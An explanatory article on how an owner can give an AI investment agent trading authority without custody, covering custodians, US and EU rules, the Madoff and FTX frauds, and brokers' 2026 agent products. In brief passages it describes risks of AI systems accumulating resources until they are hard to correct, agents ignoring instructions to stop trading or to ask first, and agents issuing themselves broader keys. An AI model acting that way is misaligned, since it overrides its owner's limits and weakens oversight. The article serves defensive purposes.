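# Separating trading authority from custody when an AI manages investments

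## What it means to trade money without holding it

An investment manager decides what to buy and sell with other people's money. A pension fund, university or family hires the manager to trade shares, bonds or other assets for a fee. The manager needs permission to trade but does not need to hold the money. In an ordinary managed account, a bank or broker holds the assets for the owner and carries out the trades the manager orders. Holding the assets, or having the power to move them out of the account, is *custody*. Permission to decide on and place trades, but not to withdraw assets, is *trading authority*. Custody and trading authority can also be separated when the manager is an AI agent, a system that chooses and places trades itself instead of recommending them to a person.

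### Owner, manager, custodian

An ordinary managed account has three parties. The owner is the person or institution whose money is invested. The manager picks the trades within written terms called the mandate, which might limit the account to large US companies. The custodian holds the assets, keeps the official record of them and reports to the owner.

In its *Investor Bulletin* on custody, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, treats an adviser as having custody if it holds client assets, can withdraw them, or can dispose of them for any purpose "other than authorized trading". A manager who can only trade client assets does not have custody under this definition.

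A small investor's broker usually executes the trades and also holds the shares, whereas a pension fund is more likely to keep its assets at a custodian bank and let its manager trade through several brokers.

### One trade, from decision to settlement

Suppose a manager decides that a company's shares are cheap at $150 and wants to buy 2,000 of them for a client, a purchase of $300,000. The manager doesn't call the client first, because the client agreed to the mandate in advance. The client sees the trade in the account record afterwards.

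The manager sends an order to a broker, perhaps with a limit on the price. The SEC's *Executing an Order* explains that even an online order goes to the broker rather than directly to the market. The broker chooses whether to send it to an exchange, an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at quoted prices), or to fill it from the broker's own inventory. The broker has a duty to seek the best execution reasonably available. The manager therefore controls what to buy, how much, and any limit on the price, while the broker controls where the order is executed. The price can move between the time the manager sends the order and the time it is executed.

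Once a seller takes the other side, the trade binds both parties, though no shares or cash have moved yet. The SEC's 2023 release shortening the US settlement cycle describes the paperwork that follows for institutional accounts. A manager often buys one large block for many clients, and *allocation* divides the block among their accounts. The broker then sends the trade details for checking (*confirmation*), and the client's side agrees to them (*affirmation*). Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that a block trade cannot settle until the manager has supplied the allocation. The manager may therefore be deciding which client gets which shares after the price is known.

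Settlement is the official transfer of securities to the buyer and cash to the seller. Since 28 May 2024, the compliance date in the SEC's *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*, most US securities have settled one business day after the trade. Two subsidiaries of DTCC, the main US post-trade processing company, handle most of this process. One is a clearing house that handles virtually all share trades between brokers, according to DTCC's *Clearing & Settlement Services*. It nets each firm's purchases and sales of a given share into a single delivery. The other is the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for banks and brokers and transfers them by changing entries in its books. It processes about 1.4 million transactions a day, worth roughly $600 billion, according to DTCC's *Equity, Corporate & Muni Debt Transaction Processing*. The depository acts on its participants' instructions, and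 for an affirmed institutional trade the participant delivering the shares must authorize the delivery. A manager that is not a participant has no account there through which to give instructions.

Institutional trades also commonly settle *delivery versus payment*, where the seller's securities move only when the buyer has paid. In the example, the custodian pays out $300,000 and receives 2,000 shares. The trade changes what the account holds but not its total value, apart from trading costs.

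Trading authority is much narrower than "control of the money" suggests. The manager can move cash or securities only by exchanging them at a price someone else in the market has accepted. But the manager can still transfer value to a seller by overpaying, and the settlement process doesn't check whether the price was sensible.

### The powers inside "managing money"

People speak of managing money as one activity, but it bundles at least seven powers that an owner can grant or withhold separately.

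| Power | What it lets the holder do | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing trades | Decide what the account buys and sells | Manager, within the mandate |
| Placing orders | Send those decisions to a broker | Manager |
| Borrowing | Buy with the broker's money, or sell borrowed shares | Manager, if the owner has opened an account that permits it |
| Moving assets out | Send cash or securities to another account | Owner |
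| Changing one's own limits | Raise caps on size or loss, or add new instruments | Owner, or the firm that enforces the limits |
| Voting shares | Vote on directors, mergers and pay | Owner, who often delegates it to the manager |
| Signing contracts | Open accounts, agree loan terms, buy stakes in private companies | Owner, or a manager with specific written authority |

The fifth row matters more than its place in the table suggests, because a manager that can change its own limits effectively has no limits.

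Brokers offer these powers in packages that don't always separate them the way an owner would want. Under Fidelity's *Authorize Others to Access Your Accounts*, "limited authority" covers buying and selling securities, trading options and borrowing on margin, while withdrawals and transfers require "full authority". Under *Trading Authorization* from RBC Direct Investing, a Canadian broker, the authorized person cannot open or close accounts or change the bank details on file, but can make transfers between ordinary investment accounts and bank accounts the owner has already registered. Both firms would describe this as letting another person trade for you, so an owner who wants to grant only trading has to check which other powers are included.

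### Short selling, leverage and margin

The borrowing row needs some explanation, since many professional strategies depend on it.

A short sale is a bet that a price will fall. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* defines it as, generally, the sale of a stock that the seller does not own or will borrow for delivery. The seller later buys the shares back and returns them. Someone who shorts 100 shares at $50 makes $1,000 if they buy them back at $40, but loses $2,000 if they buy them back at $70. The broker normally lends the shares from its own inventory, another customer's margin account or an outside lender. The SEC warns that the borrower owes interest on the loan and any dividends the shares pay, and that losses have no limit because the price can keep rising. Public's *What is a hard-to-borrow stock and Regulation SHO?* explains that the broker must reasonably believe it can find shares to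 borrow before it allows the sale.

Leverage means holding positions larger than one's own money could buy. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts gives the example of a $50 share bought with $25 of the investor's cash and $25 borrowed from the broker. If the share rises to $75, the investor makes 100 percent on the $25, while a buyer who paid in full makes 50 percent. If it falls to $15, the investor loses the whole $25 and owes the broker another $10, plus interest.

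Margin is the collateral that protects the lender when an investor borrows to buy securities. A Federal Reserve rule lets investors borrow up to half the price of the securities at purchase. After that, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires the investor's equity (the value of the securities minus the debt) to stay at or above 25 percent of the securities' market value. Many brokers require 30 to 40 percent. An investor whose equity falls below the requirement may or may not get a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral. FINRA's *Margin Regulation* confirms that brokers may sell an account's holdings at any time to cover a shortfall.

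Margin creates two risks that separating trading from custody does not remove. An agent with no power to withdraw can still lose more than the account contains, and the owner then owes the difference. By borrowing too much, it can also trigger a sale that neither it nor the owner chose, at a time the broker decides. A smaller problem is that some margin accounts allow the broker to lend out the customer's shares while a loan is outstanding, and the customer may lose the votes attached to them.

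### A $10 million example

A hypothetical account with $10 million of equity trades shares of large US companies. It owns $7.5 million of shares that the manager expects to do well (the *long* side) and has sold short $7.5 million of shares that the manager expects to do badly. The broker keeps the $7.5 million of cash from the short sales as collateral. On paper, the account therefore has $10 million in cash and $7.5 million in shares, and owes shares worth $7.5 million.

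Its *gross exposure*, the value of all positions added together, is $15 million, or one and a half times equity. Its net exposure, long minus short, is zero. If every share rises 10 percent, the long side gains $750,000 and the short side loses the same amount, so the account's value doesn't change. Profit depends on how the long shares perform relative to the short ones. If the long shares beat the short ones by 2 percentage points, the account makes $150,000, or 1.5 percent of equity, before costs. If they trail by 2 points, it loses $150,000 before costs.

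Margin rules barely constrain an account like this. The broker CenterPoint Securities explains in *Margin Requirements* that the 50 percent initial requirement applies to short sales too, so the account needs $7.5 million of equity to open its positions and has $10 million. For keeping them open, CertFuel's *Margin Requirements*, a study guide for securities exams, gives minimums of 25 percent on long positions and 30 percent on short ones, which comes to about $4.1 million here. If the long shares fell and the short ones rose by the same percentage, the account would not breach that minimum until the move reached about 38 percent, after a loss of some $5.7 million. A stricter broker requiring 40 percent on both sides would intervene at about 27 percent, after a loss of $4 million. Margin rules protect the broker's loan, so an owner who wants to stop at a loss of $500,000 has to arrange that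 separately.

### What does the trading

Three kinds of software might run the example account, and they differ in what they could do with a given set of powers.

Rule-based algorithms follow instructions that a programmer wrote, such as splitting an order into 200 pieces and sending one every two minutes, or selling if the price drops below $140. Brokers and investment firms use them for much of their routine trade execution. A wrong rule can still produce disastrous orders, but someone who reads the code can tell in advance what kinds of action are possible.

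Machine-learning models estimate patterns from past data. A typical investment model uses prices, company accounts and trading volumes to produce a number for each share, such as its expected return over the next week. Quantitative funds have used such forecasts for years. Other software, usually rule-based, converts the numbers into positions and orders, so the model can affect trades only through that software.

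Language-model agents combine these stages. They run on the same kind of model as a chatbot, read news and filings along with prices, reason in text, and call software tools to place orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent perceives market information, stores experience, reasons, trades and learns from the outcome, and contrasts this with conventional models, which only output a prediction. The paper surveys 185 studies, 80 of which had a system produce tradable actions and then measured the results.

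Those 80 are weaker evidence of working traders than the count suggests, because tests on historical data and simulations qualified alongside live trading. Only 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and 50 reported splitting their data in time order, which matters because a model tested on a period it has already read about can appear to predict it. So the published record shows that such agents can run the whole loop from reading to ordering, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they make money.

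What an agent can do also depends on its tools, which is not true of a forecasting model. An agent with a tool that places orders can trade, while one with the owner's full login can attempt anything the owner could, including a transfer.

That distinction matters to AI safety researchers, many of whom worry about AI systems accumulating money, access and influence, since a system with enough of these becomes hard to correct or switch off. One precaution is to limit the power AI systems have. But if valuable work requires an AI to acquire resources and control, every such limit makes the AI less useful, and competing companies will feel pressure to relax it. Investing can raise this problem because the work consists of directing capital, and a successful manager ends up directing more of it. The problem applies to investment work that needs the lower rows of the table above, but an agent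 that needs only the first two or three rows could choose every trade in the $10 million account without being able to send any of the money elsewhere.

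## Placing the assets with a custodian

To keep the money out of the agent's reach, a custodian outside its control must hold the assets and refuse to send them elsewhere. The owner opens an account in their own name at a bank or broker, then tells that custodian in writing what the manager may request.

### Trades but not transfers

An owner usually grants trading authority through a *limited power of attorney*. A power of attorney lets one person act for another. A general one covers almost anything the owner could do, while a limited one covers only the acts it names. For a managed account, these are normally buying, selling and giving the instructions that settle those trades. Software cannot hold a power of attorney, so the document names the person or firm that runs the AI agent.

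The document works because the custodian has a copy. If the manager asks for a wire of $300,000 to an outside bank account, the custodian checks the powers on file and refuses. The owner should also withhold some less obvious powers, such as changing the bank details or email address on the account, because a manager could use them to redirect the owner's next withdrawal or stop statements from arriving.

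Blocking transfers isn't enough, because every trade moves something out of the account. Settlement against payment, also called delivery versus payment, addresses this because the custodian releases shares only as the cash for them comes in. But custodians can also make a *free* delivery, which sends assets out without receiving anything in return. This has the same effect as a withdrawal, so the owner should keep the power to approve free deliveries.

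Some assets don't settle against payment. A buyer of a corporate loan or a stake in a private fund may pay first and get the ownership record later, so a manager could send cash to a seller who doesn't exist. The example account trades only shares of large US companies, so its owner can require settlement against payment for every trade.

Short selling makes it harder to separate custody from trading, because the broker that lends the shares needs collateral and so becomes a custodian too. The initial margin requirement ties up $7.5 million of the account's equity. The owner could keep the other $2.5 million at a separate bank, where the agent cannot trade with it and the broker cannot simply seize it. That would leave less equity at the broker to absorb losses. A broker requiring 40 percent margin would then step in after an adverse move of 10 percent on both sides of the portfolio, instead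 of 27 percent.

### Statements and reconciliation

The owner also needs to know that the assets exist, so the custodian sends its statements directly to the owner. This prevents a manager who has lost money or invented trades from altering them first.

*Reconciliation* is the regular, line-by-line comparison of the manager's records of shares, cash, and unsettled trades with the custodian's. Suppose the agent's records show 2,000 shares of a company and the custodian's show 1,800. The broker may have filled only part of the order, or allocated 200 shares to another client. The difference could also be harmless, because the manager's books change on the day of the trade and the custodian's settled holdings change a business day later. If it is a real error and nobody catches it, an agent that decides to sell all 2,000 shares will unintentionally end up short 200.

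A language-model agent may be working from its own notes of past trades, so a wrong note can affect its next decision. Someone other than the agent should compare its notes with records that come directly from the custodian. Otherwise the owner is relying on the agent's own account of its trades.

### What US law counts as custody

In the US, Rule 206(4)-2 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, known as the custody rule, requires much of this. The SEC adopted it in 1962 to protect client assets from an adviser's misconduct or financial trouble, according to Proskauer's *Regulation of Custodial Practices Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940*.

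Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR 275.206(4)–2* (2011), a registered adviser commits a fraudulent act by having custody of client money or securities unless it meets certain conditions. The main one is that a *qualified custodian*, such as a bank or a registered broker, keeps the assets in an account under the client's name or in one that contains only clients' assets. Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules* also lists notices to clients about their holdings and an annual surprise examination, in which an independent accountant verifies the assets without advance notice.

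These duties fall on the advisory firm whether a person or a program picks the trades. They don't apply to someone who uses an agent to invest their own money, though that person can use the same arrangement.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR 275.206(4)–2* (2007) defines custody to include holding the assets or "having any authority to obtain possession of them". The SEC and its staff have spent years working out what "any" covers, and they now treat the main cases as follows.

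| What the manager can do | Custody? | Surprise examination? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, with settlement against payment | No | No |
| Move assets between the owner's own accounts, as specified in writing | No | No |
| Deduct its own fee | Yes | No |
| Send money to an outside recipient under the owner's standing instruction | Yes | No, if seven conditions hold |
| Write checks on the account | Yes | Yes |

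Fee deduction counts as custody because the manager is paying itself from the client's account. Sidley's *US Securities and Exchange Commission Issues Two New Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) explains that an adviser in this position can skip the surprise examination but must follow the rest of the rule. The fees are usually small and predictable. A 1 percent annual fee on the example account would be $100,000. An owner who doesn't want the manager to have even this power can pay the invoice separately.

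A standing instruction lets the manager trigger payments to a recipient the owner chose in advance, such as a university that receives tuition each term. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade body, asked the SEC (2017) to confirm that this was not custody. The staff replied that it was custody, but that they would not seek enforcement over a missing surprise examination if seven conditions were met. These include that the owner signs an instruction naming the recipient, the custodian notifies the owner after each transfer, and the manager cannot change the recipient. ThinkAdvisor (2017) reported that the association worked out the conditions with Schwab, Fidelity, TD Ameritrade and Pershing because the custodians would have to carry out many of them.

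This model is useful for an agent that has to make some payments. The agent controls the timing and perhaps the amount, but the owner and custodian fix the destination.

A manager can also acquire custody unintentionally. According to Chapman's *The SEC provides new custody rule*, the SEC's staff warned in 2017 guidance that a custodian's standard contract may let the manager withdraw assets even when the manager's agreement with the client forbids it. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Joint Letter on the February 2017 SEC Guidance on Inadvertent Custody* argued that the client's agreement determines what the manager is authorized to do. That is a fair reading of "authorized", but the custodian is not a party to that agreement and may never have seen it. Proskauer's *SEC Issues New Sources of Custody Rule Guidance* describes one fix in the guidance, a letter to the custodian that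 limits the manager to delivery versus payment, with written consent from the client and the custodian.

An agent whose prompt forbids withdrawals but whose account permits them would have the same problem. Only a restriction that the custodian enforces will stop a withdrawal if the agent ignores its instructions or someone else gets its login.

### The attempt to treat trading as custody

In March 2023 the SEC (2023) published a proposal to replace the custody rule with a broader "safeguarding" rule. Four of the five commissioners had voted for the proposal the month before, according to Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*. The new rule would have covered nearly everything in a client's account, including swaps, loans and some digital assets. AIMA, the hedge fund industry's association, noted that discretion to trade would have been enough for an adviser to be presumed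 to have custody.

The SEC argued that a manager who can sell an asset can transfer its ownership, and that clients need protection wherever a manager has that power. But its proposal would have exempted an adviser from surprise examinations if the adviser's only form of custody was authority over trades that settle against payment.

SIFMA, which represents securities firms and asset managers, argued in *The Dodd Frank Underpinnings of the Securities and Exchange Commissions Safeguarding Proposal* (2024) that counting trading discretion as custody had "no legislative foundation" and contradicted more than 80 years of regulation. Dorsey, a law firm, pointed out that under the proposal advisers might have had custody of assets they could not send to anyone.

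The dispute is about whether a manager who can sell an asset can also take it. For shares that settle against payment, the manager mostly can't, because cash at the market price replaces the shares sold. To steal through trading, the manager would need someone to take the other side of a badly priced trade. The SEC's position is stronger for loans and private stakes, where an instruction to trade can amount to an instruction to pay.

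The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with thirteen others, and Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* noted that any future rule would need a new proposal and a new round of comments. The SEC issued a new proposal on 1 October 2026. Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026) describes an exception for discretionary trading that would apply whether or not trades settle against payment. To qualify, the manager could trade only through designated accounts in the client's name, or where the issuer records the transfer in that name. The manager could not have authority to send assets to itself or its affiliates, and could send them to anyone else only at the client's direction and in connection with trading.

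The proposal would therefore change the test from how a trade settles to where the assets can go. National Law Review's *Hold on! SEC Proposes Updates to Custody Rules* welcomes this as an answer to a long-running debate, but Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026) warns that the trading provisions could significantly broaden the rule's scope. One likely reason is that an exception implies a general rule, so if a manager fails to meet one of the exception's conditions, its trading authority could count as custody. The SEC asked for comments by 7 December 2026, and the existing rule stays in force unless the commissioners adopt the new one.

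Most of the 2026 proposal concerns crypto assets, where separating trading from custody is harder. Whoever holds the private key to a crypto wallet can move its contents, so a manager that signs its own trades can also sign a withdrawal. Under the proposal, an adviser that possesses any part of a key has custody, and Dechert notes that this includes one key in a wallet that needs several signatures. Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026) adds that at least two people, one of them from management, would have to authorize each transfer. However, the SEC regards Bitcoin and Ether as generally outside the custody rule for clients other than regulated funds, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026). An individual who lets an agent trade Bitcoin would therefore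 have to arrange the separation privately.

### The European depositary

European Union law gives the asset holder a larger role. A fund must appoint a single *depositary*, which cannot be the fund's manager. This requirement is in both the 2011 directive on alternative investment fund managers, which covers hedge funds and private equity, and the directive on UCITS, the main type of EU retail fund.

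A depositary holds the fund's securities, as a US custodian does, and also monitors its cash. Under the rules that the European Commission adopted for alternative funds in December 2012, it reconciles cash movements daily, or as they happen if they are rare, and looks for significant flows that don't fit the fund's business. It must carry out the manager's instructions unless they conflict with the law or the fund's rules. If it loses a security in its custody, it must generally return an identical one or the equivalent amount of money.

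Suppose an agent whose mandate allows only large US companies buys shares in a small Australian mining firm. A US custodian would normally settle the trade, because the instruction is valid and the payment is in order. An EU depositary has to monitor investment restrictions and leverage limits, so it should notice the breach and raise it with the manager, though often only after the trade. An owner outside the EU can pay the custodian or an independent administrator for a similar check of holdings against the mandate. Blocking the order before it reaches the market is better than either arrangement, and neither one assesses whether a permitted trade is wise.

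A depositary also must not delegate custody to the firm managing the assets. The Swiss bank UBS was the depositary for LuxAlpha, a Luxembourg fund. According to the complaint that a US bankruptcy trustee filed against UBS in 2010, the bank delegated custody of the fund's assets to Bernard Madoff's firm, which was also managing them.

### When the manager holds the money

Madoff ran a New York brokerage that also managed money for clients. His firm made the investment decisions, claimed to execute the trades, held the assets, and produced the statements. When he pleaded guilty in March 2009, he told the court that he had never invested the clients' money as promised, but had deposited it at Chase Manhattan Bank and used it to pay clients who asked for withdrawals. According to the criminal charges, his firm's last statements showed a total of $64.8 billion in about 4,800 accounts, but the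 firm held only a small fraction of that amount.

An independent custodian for Madoff's clients would have had no shares to list on its statements, and the first reconciliation would have exposed the gap. The SEC could have found the same gap by checking with the Depository Trust Company. Its inspector general reported in August 2009 that enforcement staff had obtained Madoff's account number there in 2006, and that Madoff expected this to end the fraud. The staff did not follow up with the depository.

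Katten traces the SEC's 2009 tightening of the custody rule to the Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford frauds. Advisers could still use an affiliated custodian, but they had to obtain a report on its internal controls from an accounting firm registered with and inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator. The 2026 proposal would keep requiring the accountants to be independent but would drop the registration and inspection requirement, partly because the board's inspections focus on audits of public companies.

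FTX, a crypto exchange that failed, held its customers' deposits. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. In a December 2022 complaint, the SEC alleged that customers had sent dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and that FTX gave Alameda a virtually unlimited line of credit funded by customer assets. FTX's software automatically sold other borrowers' positions when their collateral ran low, but it exempted Alameda.

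John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, listed the secret exemption and the lack of daily reconciliation of positions on the blockchain in a court declaration in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. At sentencing, the judge put customers' losses at $8 billion, although the bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to plan to repay most customers at November 2022 prices.

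FTX's customers saw balances on a screen, as Madoff's clients did on paper, but the company spending the money supplied the figures. FTX also shows that the separation has to include affiliates. If one company sells an AI trading agent and its sister company holds the deposits, the owner has two contracts, but a single party may still control the money, and a change to one setting could remove the barrier between the two companies.

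### What a custodian does not catch

A custodian can fail too. Securities that a US bank holds in custody don't become the bank's property, but cash on deposit is a debt the bank owes the customer. When a US broker fails and assets are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash. That is a small part of a $10 million account, so large owners look at the custodian's finances as well as its controls, and keep little idle cash there. A custodian may also pay a fraudulent transfer request sent from the owner's own email address, so many custodians phone the owner on a known number before sending a large sum to a new recipient.

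The most important gap is that a custodian does not judge whether an investment is good. A manager can overpay, trade so often that costs consume the returns, or do worse damage through trades alone, and each trade will still settle properly. If the long shares in the example account trail the short ones by 10 percentage points, the account loses $750,000 before costs. The custodian will have released every asset against payment, the reconciliation will show no differences, and the owner will receive an accurate statement showing $9.25 million.

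## Giving an AI agent access that can trade but not withdraw

An AI agent sends requests through software, perhaps hundreds of times a day, so the custodian's computers have to check them against the powers the owner granted. The owner sets this up by giving the agent its own login, with fewer powers than the owner's.

### Keys, tokens and passwords

Programs usually reach a broker or exchange through an *application programming interface* (API), a fixed set of requests that the firm's computers accept from other software. A program can request a share price, for example, or place an order. Each request carries a credential, often an *API key*, which is a long secret string tied to an account and to certain permissions on it. The firm's server checks those permissions, then carries out the request or rejects it.

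Crypto exchanges commonly let the owner switch reading, trading and withdrawing on or off separately when creating a key. A key with withdrawals switched off is a *trade-only key*. If someone uses that key to try to send $50,000 to an outside address, the server rejects the request, whether the agent misunderstood its task or a thief copied the key. The thief could still place harmful trades but could not withdraw the funds directly. The owner should also withhold the power to create keys, because an agent with that power could issue itself one that allows withdrawals.

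An agent that logs in with the owner's password has none of these restrictions. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a bank's systems cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer. The agent has the customer's full permissions and no limits of its own, and there is no separate record of what it did. It also defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check (such as a code sent to a phone) meant to show that the customer is present.

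*OAuth*, a common standard for granting access, lets an owner give an agent access without sharing a password. The owner signs in on the broker's site and approves the connection, and the broker then issues the agent's software a *token*, a credential that carries only the approved powers. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the documentation for a tool that runs trading agents, describes how the owner clicks a button in the tool, signs in and approves access at Robinhood, a US broker, and returns with the account connected.

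Keys and tokens can also be set to expire. If a key expires after 30 days, the owner has to decide every month whether the agent should continue, and a forgotten key doesn't stay usable for years. The owner can revoke a key sooner without changing the password or interrupting other software that uses the account. Revoking it blocks new requests, but orders already in the market may still execute, and the agent's positions remain open.

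Written instructions to the agent cannot replace these controls. CrossTrade connects AI systems to trading accounts, and its *AI Trading Agents Disclaimer* warns that an agent may duplicate an order when its software retries a request, or ignore an instruction to stop trading or to ask first. CrossTrade carries out whatever the agent requests within the access the owner approved.

### A separate account and a list of instruments

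A trade-only key still lets an agent trade with everything in the account. An owner with $100 million at one broker who wants an agent to manage $10 million can open a sub-account, transfer $10 million into it and issue a key for that account alone. The agent then cannot trade with the other $90 million. Only the owner's login can move money between the two accounts.

Borrowing weakens this protection. If margin losses exceed the sub-account's balance, many margin agreements let the broker collect the debt from the owner's other accounts at the same firm, which is a reason to keep the $90 million at a different firm. A cash account avoids this risk because the agent can only buy with money already in it. The example account can't be a cash account, though, because it has to borrow shares to sell them short.

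The owner can also restrict the key or account to a list of instruments. For the example account, this might be shares of the 500 largest US companies, and the broker's server would reject an order for anything else. Such a list excludes contracts that can create large debts from a small trade, and obscure shares that a thief's accomplice could sell to the account at an absurd price.

The separation fails if the agent can log in as the owner. An agent running on the owner's computer may be able to read saved passwords, open the owner's email or use a browser that is already signed in to the broker. The risk is realistic because Robinhood supports Claude Code and Codex, programming assistants that can run commands on a computer. The owner can reduce the risk by running the agent on a separate machine that has only the agent's own credentials.

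### The products brokers launched in 2026

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on 27 May, letting customers connect an AI agent made by another company. The agent trades in a dedicated account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. Agents connect through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services by calling named tools.

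According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read the balances, positions, account numbers and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those it cannot trade in. This might help the agent avoid buying more of something the owner already holds elsewhere, but it also sends the owner's full financial position at the broker to an AI company, under that company's privacy terms. Read access alone doesn't let anyone move money, but the data could help a criminal impersonate the owner.

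In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools that an agent could call. Most looked up information such as prices and past orders. One simulated an order and returned warnings, one placed an order and one cancelled it. None could withdraw money. The agent could place only long share orders, so it could not have managed the example account there, which had $7.5 million sold short.

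According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, other firms limit agents in different ways. Public, another US broker, began rolling out its Agents on 31 March. The customer must approve an agent before it starts, and the agent stays inside Public's own system. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, introduced Coinbase for Agents on 11 June with caps that the customer sets on trade size and spending, and compared it to handing over a gift card. Composer, which the US financial company SoFi launched in late June, follows rules that the customer sets and can test on past data, so it is closer to a rule-based algorithm than to an agent that judges each trade itself.

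The owner bears any market losses in all of these products. Robinhood has two rows in the table because it later added an agent inside its own app.

| Product | What the agent can reach | Owner's approval | Limits | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, with an outside agent | Trades in a dedicated account, reads all accounts | Optional for each trade | Money deposited; long share orders only at first | Owner, including losses from the agent's errors |
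| Robinhood Agents, inside the app | Trades in a dedicated account | Each trade, unless the owner turns this off | Money deposited, and limits the owner sets | Owner |
| Public's Agents | Public's own system | Before the agent starts | Agent cannot act outside Public | Owner |
| SoFi's Composer | Composer's platform | When the owner activates the rules | The owner's rules | Owner |
| Coinbase for Agents | Crypto trading and spending | In advance, by setting caps | Trade size and spending | Owner |

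A dedicated account and a spending cap both limit the damage an agent can do. With a $5,000 account, the agent can still trade the same $5,000 repeatedly, losing a little to trading costs each time, whereas a cap on total spending stops it after a certain amount of trading. Approving each trade gives the owner the most control, but it is impractical when the agent trades hundreds of times a day, and it helps little if the owner approves trades without reading them.

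Webull, another broker with an agent service, also offers margin trading to customers it approves. Before connecting an agent there, an owner should check whether it will trade in a separate account. If the agent shares the main account and can borrow, the owner's existing investments become collateral for its trades.

Robinhood's liability terms remove a protection that an ordinary managed account provides. An investment manager has legal duties to the account's owner and can be liable for breaking them. Under Robinhood's terms, every decision the agent makes is legally the customer's own, so the customer is both owner and manager. Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agent and accepts no responsibility for losses from its decisions. Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve a dispute, but this does not guarantee a refund.

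An institution could avoid this by hiring an advisory firm to run an agent for it. The firm would hold the limited power of attorney and be responsible for the agent's trades.

### How Robinhood widened its agents' scope

At the May launch, Robinhood described share trading as a beta test and said that options, crypto, event contracts and futures would follow. Options came soon afterwards, and on 1 July the company confirmed that crypto was next, according to Finder. Each addition changes how much the dedicated account protects its owner. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. The buyer can lose only what they paid for it, but Robinhood warns in its disclosures that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. An agent that can use those strategies could lose more than the owner deposited and leave them in debt.

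On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which lets customers build an agent inside its app with a model from OpenAI or another AI developer. By default, the customer must approve each trade. The company also plans a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent can repeat overnight. A customer who runs Loops overnight would have to turn off approval for each trade or wake up to approve orders.

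More than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by then, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account. Most of these uses were probably requests for prices and balances, so the total is a poor measure of how much the agents traded.

The built-in agent may also make it harder for Robinhood to deny liability. The broker disclaimed responsibility in May partly because it had no control over agents customers brought from elsewhere. In the new product, Robinhood chooses which models to offer and designs the agent around them, so a regulator or court might not accept that the agent is just somebody else's tool.

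Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told CNBC that "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent", which, taken literally, includes withdrawals. The company's Agentic Credit Card already lets an agent make payments with a virtual card, up to a spending limit that only the customer controls. The card and the trading account use separate connections, so an agent with only the trading connection cannot make payments. If the owner connects the same agent to both, it can trade and pay merchants.

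Robinhood runs the server that defines the tools, so it can add new ones after a customer has connected an agent. The customer should check whether new tools require approval or become available to connected agents automatically.

### Why Schwab and JPMorgan kept outside agents out

In October 2026 several large US financial firms took the opposite approach, partly in response to Muse, a personal AI assistant that Meta had launched several weeks earlier. The launch raised the prospect of customers giving Muse their bank passwords.

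Pan (2026) reported in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts on 14 October that the broker was blocking unauthorized agents that tried to log in for clients. Schwab held $13.3 trillion of client assets at the time. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, Wurster said there were ten to twenty blocked attempts a week for major agents. That is very few for a firm of Schwab's size, though the count covers only attempts Schwab detected.

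JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts. Customers can still share balances and other data through services such as Plaid, which connect bank accounts to other apps, but those connections cannot pay bills or move money. Citigroup took a similar position. Wells Fargo did not block agents, but under its new terms, effective 24 November, customers use them at their own risk and any transaction an agent starts counts as authorized.

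JPMorgan's revised terms are similar and take effect on 1 January 2027. A customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Robinhood's terms also put the loss on the customer, but someone who deposits $5,000 for an agent that can only buy shares risks that $5,000. A bank customer who shares a password accepts responsibility for anything the password allows, including a transfer of the whole balance. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that giving an agent access is different from approving each thing it does, and that liability would also depend on the law and the circumstances.

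The firms' security argument is strong against password sharing but weaker against a trade-only token. Once an agent has the customer's full login, the bank cannot tell which actions the customer intended, and criminals can build fake agents that look like real ones. With a token, the bank knows an agent is making the request and can reject anything the token doesn't permit.

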